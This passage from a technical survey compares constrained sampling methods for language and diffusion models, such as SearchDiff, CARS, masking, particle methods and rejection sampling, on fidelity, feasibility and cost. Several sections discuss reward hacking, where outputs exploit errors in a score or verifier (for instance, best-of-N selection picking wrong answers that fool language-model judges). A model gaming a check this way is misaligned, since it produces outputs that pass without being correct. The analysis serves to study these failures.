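|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 110.0 | 0.48 |
| None | 32 | 143.2 | 0.62 |
| None | 128 | 145.0 | 0.65 |
| Last step only | 1 | 419.2 | 0.66 |
| Last step only | 32 | 456.2 | 0.72 |
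| Last step only | 128 | 500.2 | 0.73 |
| Every step | 1 | 433.8 | 0.67 |
| Every step | 32 | 470.2 | 0.73 |
| Every step | 128 | 514.2 | 0.75 |

Editing accounts for most of the improvement. With one candidate, editing roughly quadruples the number of molecules within the limit, while using 128 candidates without editing increases it by only about a third. Editing only in the last step gives almost the same result as editing throughout, so for this task ordinary generation followed by editing would do nearly as well as the full method.

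Extra candidates have only a small effect because SearchDiff fills all the masked positions independently after a single network run. This takes much less compute than generating finished outputs with the base model, but the candidates are worse. About 12% of the base model's finished outputs meet the limit and the other criteria, so the best of 32 would pass about 98% of the time, ignoring duplicates.

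### Sudoku and satisfiability

The two logic tasks come from *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024). V again counts duplicates in Sudoku and unsatisfied clauses in satisfiability. Ta and colleagues compared SearchDiff with GPT-2-style autoregressive models.

| Method | Parameters | Sudoku | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 6 million | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Masked diffusion, search in the last step | 6 million | 92.2% | 11.4% |
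| SearchDiff | 6 million | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| Autoregressive | 6 million | 31.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoregressive | 85 million | 26.6% | 94.0% |
| Autoregressive | 303 million | 23.2% | 94.4% |

For Sudoku, unlike for molecules, searching only at the end hardly helps. The difference between the constraints may explain this. A finished grid can be stuck in a local minimum, but if some positions are still masked, the network can predict them again after each improvement. SearchDiff improves Sudoku accuracy most when the model fills the whole grid in one step, from 69.3% to 91.4%.

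On satisfiability, SearchDiff improves its base model almost eightfold but still does worse than even the autoregressive model of the same size. The problem has only seven variables, so a program can find a solution by trying all 128 assignments. Testing all seven single-variable changes once in each of 20 denoising steps would take more checks than that, 140.

A better base model can also make search unnecessary. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 6 million parameters, giving more weight to tokens the model predicted poorly. It solved all 1,000 test Sudokus without search and was more accurate than autoregressive models on satisfiability. The 9.6% in the table therefore probably reflects a weakness specific to SearchDiff's base model, and much of SearchDiff's gain comes from making up for it.

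### Whether SearchDiff preserves fidelity

Ta and colleagues define their target as the base model's distribution restricted to C, and name fidelity as one of two requirements for a sampler. They conclude that SearchDiff improves faithfulness to the data, but they report validity, novelty, distinctness and property scores, none of which measures distance from the conditional target. A sampler could do well on all of them and still produce some kinds of feasible molecule far too often.

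SearchDiff has a bias that extra candidates can't remove. The two-branch example shows this if we treat it as a masked sequence with one position for the branch and one for the ending. When both are masked, the network gives A a probability of 90% and the feasible ending 9.9%, and SearchDiff draws the two independently. Selection and editing make the ending feasible, but they don't change the probability of A, because the ending is valid after either branch.

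The result then depends on which position the sampler fills first. If it fills the branch first, A appears 90% of the time, and the search then supplies the feasible ending, as local masking does. If it fills the ending first, the network conditions on that ending when it predicts the branch, and A appears 9% of the time. Filling the positions one at a time in random order therefore gives A about half the time. All the outputs are feasible, but the total variation distance from the target is about 0.4.

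Fidelity would be easy to measure on some of the paper's own tasks. About half of the base model's peptides already pass, so rejection sampling needs only about two draws for each sample from the target. One could compare the lengths, charges and amino acids of the accepted peptides with those of SearchDiff's peptides. On satisfiability, one could use formulas with more than one solution and count how often each method returns each of the 128 assignments.

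Correcting SearchDiff's outputs with importance weights would be difficult because the weight of an output x depends on q(x), the probability that the method returns x. This probability is a sum over all the candidates and edits that could have led to x. In the three-bit example, four different strings end up as 000. Over 32 steps with thousands of possible edits, the sum is too large to calculate. Zhu and colleagues note that uncorrected bias in guided diffusion has been linked to reward hacking, in which outputs score highly without being good.

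A sampler can edit its output and still preserve the correct distribution. Jeon and colleagues extend the backtracking walk VGB to masked diffusion models. Their sampler can fill or remask any position, while VGB can only add or erase the last token. It reaches the target proportions in the long run despite errors in its estimates, and under a similar assumption about those errors, the number of steps still grows roughly with the square of the sequence length.

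This walk can also repair a bad output. On strings of nested brackets, it corrected 99.4% of faulty outputs in about 30 moves. The left-to-right version corrected 25.6%, because it has to erase everything after an early mistake. A version with momentum put 90.6% of new molecules in the top 5% for drug-likeness, compared with 41.0% for best-of-16 with a similar budget.

These experiments don't test the theorem, though. For editing, Jeon and colleagues return the best complete output the walk has found, again without correcting for that choice. They measure success rates and, for molecules, how many successful outputs are distinct, but not the distance from the target.

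### When the bias is worth accepting

Search is most useful when the base model almost never produces an acceptable output. Ta and colleagues don't compare SearchDiff with plain rejection, but their running times allow an estimate of how the two compare. Dividing the time per sequence by the share of acceptable outputs gives the average time per acceptable output.

| Task | Rejection from the base model | SearchDiff |
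|---|---|---|
| Molecules with synthetic accessibility at most 4 | 5.8 s | 23.3 s |
| Molecules with synthetic accessibility at most 3 and drug-likeness at least 0.6 | About 570 s | About 20 s |
| Peptides | 1.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Transfer RNA | 33 s | 11 s |

For the looser molecule constraint, rejection is about four times as fast and has no bias. Rejection doesn't raise drug-likeness, but a user who only needs accessible molecules has no reason to search. For peptides, the times are close enough that rejection is the better choice because of its greater fidelity. Search is clearly faster for transfer RNA and for the stricter molecule constraint, where only about one base sample in 850 is acceptable. The estimate for the stricter molecule constraint assumes SearchDiff takes as long per molecule as it does under the looser one. Both columns also depend on the number of sequences drawn, because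 larger samples contain more duplicates.

The case for search is even stronger when the aim is to go beyond the training data. Ta and colleagues counted generated molecules with a higher drug-likeness than any in the training set. The base model produced none, TreeG-SC averaged 0.6 per run, and SearchDiff averaged 332.4. The conditional target is little use here because the base model gives such molecules too little probability.

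But a search that goes beyond the training data also relies more on the score. Guo and colleagues found a sign of this when they steered a DNA model with gradients from a classifier. For one cell type, raising the guidance strength from 100 to 200 increased the classifier's average probability for that type from 0.75 to 0.89, but it also increased the distance between the generated sequences and real ones of that type from 125 to 213.

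## Fidelity, feasibility and cost compared

To measure feasibility, one draws outputs, runs the check and counts how many pass. Fidelity is harder to measure, because nobody can list all the feasible texts a language model might produce and add up their probabilities.

### Measuring fidelity

In some small tasks, an experimenter can list every feasible output. In the earlier example of 17 equally likely binary strings, masking returns 00000 half the time, so its total variation distance from the target is 0.44. The experimenter can estimate this distance by drawing 1,000 strings and comparing each string's frequency with 1/17. Sampling noise would give even an exact sampler an estimated distance of about 0.05, far below 0.44.

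Rejection sampling can supply reference samples from the target when Z isn't too small. One can then compare a method's samples with these on any feature, such as length or the position of a required word. Kim and colleagues tested GUARD this way.

For most language tasks, experimenters instead estimate the KL divergence from the base model. Parys and colleagues use 100 samples per method and task. Even for an exact sampler, this estimate stays above zero because it includes −log Z and error from the small sample.

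Suppose the target is uniform over a million strings and Z is 1%. One sampler is exact, and another returns only 1,000 of these strings, each equally often.

| Sampler | True KL from the base model | Average estimate from 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Restricted to 1,000 strings | 11.5 | 13.9 |

The estimates are almost the same, although the restricted sampler misses 99.9% of the target. Counting repeats would work better here, since the restricted sampler produces about five matching pairs in 100 draws and the exact sampler produces almost none. The estimate is better at detecting a sampler that returns strings that have low probability under the base model, as masking often does.

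Estimates are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size, because the error depends on the number of samples. *AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes another correction for masking, tracks convergence by computing the divergence over a sliding window that always holds a quarter of the samples.

Ratios of these estimates can mislead. Parys and colleagues report that on database queries, masking's estimated divergence was 3.2 times that of CARS, their exact adaptive sampler. Both estimates include −log Z and small-sample error, so masking isn't 3.2 times as far from the target as CARS, whose true distance is zero. The difference between two estimates is more informative because −log Z cancels.

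Validity and diversity scores can't replace these measurements. In the two-branch example, 9% of the target's outputs start with A, compared with 90% under masking. All outputs are valid in both cases. If diversity is the chance that two outputs differ, it is 0.17 for the target and 0.18 for masking, so neither score shows that the proportions are almost reversed. An even split between A and B would also differ from the target, but it would have the highest diversity, 0.5.

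Task results, such as how much of a program the generated test files exercise, show whether a sampler is useful for a user's purpose. They are only indirect evidence of fidelity, because a sampler can do well on a task without matching the target distribution.

### A head-to-head comparison

Parys and colleagues compared seven methods on the same models and grammars. Four are exact: plain rejection, adaptive rejection, CARS, and a simpler version of CARS that rules out only invalid first tokens. The other three are masking, AWRS (the particle method that estimates its weights from a few checks), and the Markov chain method that truncates an output and regenerates the rest.

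Parys and colleagues counted how many outputs the model had to generate to obtain 100 valid ones. For the approximate methods, the settings determine this number. Masking always needs 100 generations. AWRS was given ten particles and the chain ten steps, so each needs 1,000. They describe these as the best settings from the original papers, although the main comparison in the AWRS paper used five particles. Because the settings were fixed, the experiment doesn't show how few particles or steps would have been enough.

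#### Test files for fuzzing

In the first benchmark, each method generated test files for a JSON library, the SQLite database and an XML parser. Each method could generate up to 2,000 files to find 100 valid ones. A fuzzer then ran on the valid files for an hour, five times per method, and the experimenters counted the lines of code it reached. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the prompt contained examples but not the grammar.

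| Method | JSON: generations | JSON: lines | SQL: generations | SQL: lines | XML: generations | XML: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or adaptive rejection | Over 2,000 | – | Over 2,000 | – | Over 2,000 | – |
| First-token rejection | 601 | 3,120 | 1,960 | 22,223 | 893 | 7,966 |
| CARS | 130 | 3,230 | 1,004 | 22,456 | 440 | 7,984 |
| Masking | 100 | 2,870 | 100 | 20,726 | 100 | 7,117 |
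| Markov chain | 1,000 | 3,100 | 1,000 | 21,041 | 1,000 | 7,964 |

AWRS is missing because it couldn't complete a single file with these grammars within the available memory and time.

First-token rejection and CARS sample from the same distribution, so they should differ only in how much computation they need. Yet their JSON coverage differs by 110 lines, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This is probably because the five fuzzing runs reused one set of files, in which case the intervals omit the random variation from sampling those files. A gap of this size between CARS and the Markov chain is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. On JSON, the chain covers 130 fewer lines than CARS with Llama but 100 more with Qwen2.5-7B. Masking covers 360 fewer lines than CARS on JSON, and the gap is much larger on SQL. These differences are harder to explain by chance.

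The chain's ten steps also took more generations than CARS needed on JSON and XML. When Parys and colleagues compared the two at a similar number of generations per XML file, the chain diverged clearly more from the base model than CARS did.

Exact methods did worst on SQL when the prompt included the grammar. With Qwen2.5-7B, none found 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts. With Llama, only first-token rejection reached 100, after about 1,560 attempts. This is puzzling, because CARS rules out the same first tokens and more, so its acceptance rate should be at least as high. With Qwen2.5-14B, CARS reached 100 after 1,883 attempts according to the paper's table, but no exact method did according to its text.

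The comparison also leaves out the SQL task with a mandatory timeout, on which CARS nearly always failed. Approximate methods have the greatest advantage on such tasks, so the results above somewhat favour exact sampling.

#### Molecules

The second benchmark task was to generate molecules from three industrial classes. A grammar enforced the SMILES notation and the chemical group that defines each class. Each method ran until it had produced 100 different molecules or made 1,000 attempts.

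Nearly all of CARS's savings came from one class, the acrylates. With Llama-3.1-8B, plain rejection would have needed an estimated 2,100 attempts for acrylates, adaptive rejection needed 871, and CARS needed 277. For chain extenders, all four exact methods needed between 105 and 108 attempts, because almost every output passed. A better model also reduces the advantage. With Llama-3.1-70B, plain rejection needed 432 attempts for acrylates and CARS needed 198.

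The acrylate results suggest that ten steps were too few for the Markov chain. All its molecules satisfied the grammar, but the chemistry program RDKit could read only 57% of them, compared with 61% for masking and 93% for CARS. If the chain had come close to the target, its percentage should have been near that of CARS.

The Qwen2.5-7B results show why the quality scores don't measure fidelity. For isocyanates, masking had a higher average score for ease of synthesis than CARS (0.58 against 0.43) and slightly higher diversity (0.79 against 0.76). For acrylates, CARS's molecules had a diversity of 0.81 with Llama but only 0.25 with Qwen. An exact sampler reproduces the base model's lack of variety.

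#### Database queries

The third benchmark used 1,034 questions about databases from the Spider dataset. Each method generated one SQL query per question, and a query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. The grammar covered only SQL syntax.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 8B | Generations per query | Accuracy, Llama 70B | Generations per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
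| Plain rejection | 57.6% | 2.06 | 67.6% | 1.15 |
| Adaptive rejection | 57.4% | 1.39 | 67.8% | 1.06 |
| First-token rejection | 57.3% | 1.86 | 67.7% | 1.10 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 | 67.8% | 1.03 |
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| AWRS | 56.7% | 10.00 | 66.5% | 10.00 |
| Markov chain | 56.9% | 10.00 | 66.7% | 10.00 |

The differences among the first four rows are noise, since those methods sample from the same distribution. With Qwen2.5-14B, this noise reached 1.3 percentage points. AWRS and the Markov chain scored about one point below the exact methods. That gap is within the noise for a single model, but it is probably real because both scored below every exact method on all four models tested.

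Masking lost about five points on every model, even the 70B model, whose unconstrained queries usually passed the grammar. Plain rejection is a good choice in this case because it needs only 15% more generations than masking and no prefix check.

#### Where rejection failed

In a planning benchmark, neither plain nor adaptive rejection with Llama 8B produced 100 valid plans in 1,000 attempts, while 61% of CARS's attempts were valid. In a program-synthesis benchmark with a limit of 10,000 attempts per problem, plain rejection often found no valid programs. CARS needed 16 times fewer attempts than adaptive rejection on the bit-vector problems and 4.5 times fewer on the others. The prefix check therefore makes exact sampling practical on many tasks where plain rejection fails.

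### Model calls and constraint checks

Counting generations is reasonable when the model takes most of the running time. When Parys and colleagues profiled CARS on 37 runs, the language model accounted for about 76% of the running time, constraint checking for 18%, and the trie of invalid prefixes for 4%. CARS reused a stored answer from the grammar for about 70% of its token decisions, which reduced the time spent on checking.

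The comparison covers only constraints for which software can quickly check the whole vocabulary after any prefix. If checking a prefix is slow, masking and CARS take a lot of computation because both must check every possible next token. AWRS usually checks only a few tokens per step, so it could then take the least computation of the three.

A slow check on finished outputs also changes the ranking, because search needs fewer generations than rejection but many more checks. If generating an output takes time g and checking it takes time c, rejection takes (g + c)/Z on average. In the transfer RNA task, rejection took an estimated 33 seconds per acceptable sequence and SearchDiff took 11. About one base sample in 40 was acceptable, so a check that took one second longer would raise the time for rejection to 73 seconds. With the same slower check, a search that tries all 330 single-letter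 changes once and succeeds 70% of the time would need at least 480 seconds.

Particle methods face the same problem if they score every partial sample. Ten particles scored at 50 steps need 500 checks. With a ten-second simulator, those checks take 83 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for rejection at Z = 0.1. Scoring at only a few steps reduces the number of checks but gives the sampler fewer chances to drop bad particles.

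The next table compares the main methods, assuming the check is correct.

| Method | Access needed | Feasibility | Fidelity at a finite budget | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Yes/no check on finished outputs | 100% of returned outputs | Exact | 1/Z generations and checks | Returns nothing when Z is tiny |
| CARS | Fast prefix check and token probabilities | 100% of returned outputs | Exact | Rejected generations, memory | Gains little when errors appear late |
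| Trained proposal with rejection | Yes/no check and p(x) | 100% of returned outputs | Approximate | Training for each constraint | Proposal misses some kinds of output |
| Local masking | Prefix check | 100% of outputs that finish | Biased at any budget | Checking the vocabulary at each token | Wrong proportions, unfinished outputs |
| Particles, including AWRS | Prefix check or score for partial outputs | 100% if a feasible particle survives | Improves with more particles | Particles times steps | Particles become near-copies |
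| Markov chain with masking | Prefix check and p(x) | 100% if masking finishes | Improves with more steps | Sequential regeneration | Stays in one region |
| Backtracking (VGB) | Estimate of h and a final check | 100% with an exact final check | Improves with more steps | Steps grow with the square of length | Very slow if the estimate is poor |
| Guidance | Gradient, or many sampled checks | Not guaranteed | Depends on the gradient estimate | Network runs and checks at every step | No signal if all trial samples fail |
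| Search and repair | Graded score on finished outputs | Not guaranteed | No guarantee at any budget | Checks on candidate edits | Local traps, errors in the score |

### When the check is wrong

A check that is rarely wrong can still accept many infeasible outputs when feasible ones are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's outputs are feasible, and the check passes all of these and wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million outputs, it passes 1,000 feasible ones and 999 infeasible ones, so about half of the accepted samples are infeasible.

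In general, let r be the share of truly feasible outputs, τ the probability that the check passes a feasible output, and f the probability that it passes an infeasible one. The share of accepted outputs that are truly feasible, or precision, is

τr / (τr + f(1 − r)).

With τ = 1 and f = 0.1%, precision depends strongly on r:

| Truly feasible outputs | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
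| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |

Drawing more samples doesn't raise this limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that a sampler that draws N outputs and returns a random accepted one succeeds with probability equal to the check's precision times the chance that at least one output passes. In the example, it returns a truly feasible output 43% of the time with 1,000 draws and 50% of the time with 10,000. Rejection sampling is still exact, but it samples from all outputs that pass the check, including infeasible ones that the check wrongly accepts.

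Human evaluations show the same pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic verifier. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when the model needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that judged the same answers found far fewer errors, with rates of 24% and 13% in the hardest group.

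The molecule experiments provide another example if we treat the grammar as an imperfect check for real molecules. Among acrylates from Llama 8B that passed the grammar, RDKit rejected 7% of those sampled with CARS and 39% of those sampled with masking. Masking can force the model into strings to which it assigns low probability, which may more often contain mistakes that the grammar doesn't catch. For isocyanates from Qwen2.5-7B, however, the rates were 13% with CARS and 10% with masking.

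#### Why search can make errors more common

Rejection sampling accepts false positives only as often as the base model produces them. Search looks for outputs that pass, including ones the check passes by mistake. Suppose a repair program tries 330 single changes to an infeasible sequence, none of which makes it truly feasible. If the check wrongly passes each changed sequence with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the program has a 28% chance of finding at least one false positive. A true repair might need several coordinated changes, which a search that makes one change at a time could miss.

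Choosing the highest score causes a related problem. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches the precision among the top-scoring outputs, which can be higher or lower than the average precision. For example, suppose half of all outputs are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct outputs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. About 69% of outputs with a score near 1 are correct, but only about one in 1,500 of those with a score near 6. Choosing the highest score from a large enough sample would therefore almost always return an incorrect output, even though correct outputs score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) identifies this case, in which normally distributed scores vary too much among incorrect answers,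 as one cause of reward hacking.

Adding checks helps only if they make different mistakes. In the example with 50% precision, a second check with the same error rate would raise precision to 99.9% if its errors were independent, but would leave it at 50% if it made the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote among more judges lowered the achievable precision on MATH-500, because it increased false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. It did not lower the achievable precision on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

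*Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar result for code. A verifier wrote its own tests and used them to choose among 64 candidate programs for tasks with a false premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 didn't change the rate of avoidable wrong choices on one benchmark and lowered it by only 2.6 points on another. The paper attributes this to errors that the verifier carries into its tests, so extra tests repeat them.

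Most of this evidence concerns choosing among finished samples. Editing samples to reduce their violation should be at least as vulnerable, because it can reach false positives that the base model would almost never write. None of these experiments tests that directly. Users can measure the problem by checking a random sample of accepted outputs with a slower, independent method. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points.

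### Fine-tuning for the constraint

Constraint-aware fine-tuning trains the model to satisfy the constraint, so sampling needs less correction. In *Integration Matters*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) run the full denoising process during training and adjust added parameters to reduce the violation of the final sample. In their test on simulated balls bouncing in a box, balls overlapped in 39.8% of cases under the base model, 0.01% after fine-tuning and 0% with gradient guidance during sampling. But guidance made the balls jitter, and their energy, which should stay constant, deviated by up to 2.97 units, compared with 0.06 after fine-tuning and 0.03 in the real simulation. A likelihood-based measure of fidelity also fell much less with fine-tuning than with guidance.

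Fine-tuning's advantage over guidance depends on the settings. On one traffic dataset, 3.78% of the trajectories predicted with guidance went off the road, compared with 0.30% for the fine-tuned model. In *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, Liang and colleagues had reported 0.29% for guidance on the same traffic scenario and 0.44% for an earlier fine-tuning method.

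Christopher and colleagues isolated the effect of training by using the same projection-based sampler with and without it. Training reduced the error for images of porous materials from 0.500 to 0.369, and both versions met the porosity requirement exactly. It also reduced the error in average solutions on three of four physics problems but raised it on the fourth. For wind fields, training made the average more accurate but the variance less accurate.

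All three fine-tuning methods need derivatives of the violation or the projection, so they can't use a black-box check directly. Kruszewski and colleagues' training method needs only a yes/no check, but the trained model can still produce infeasible outputs, so the user has to keep checking its outputs.
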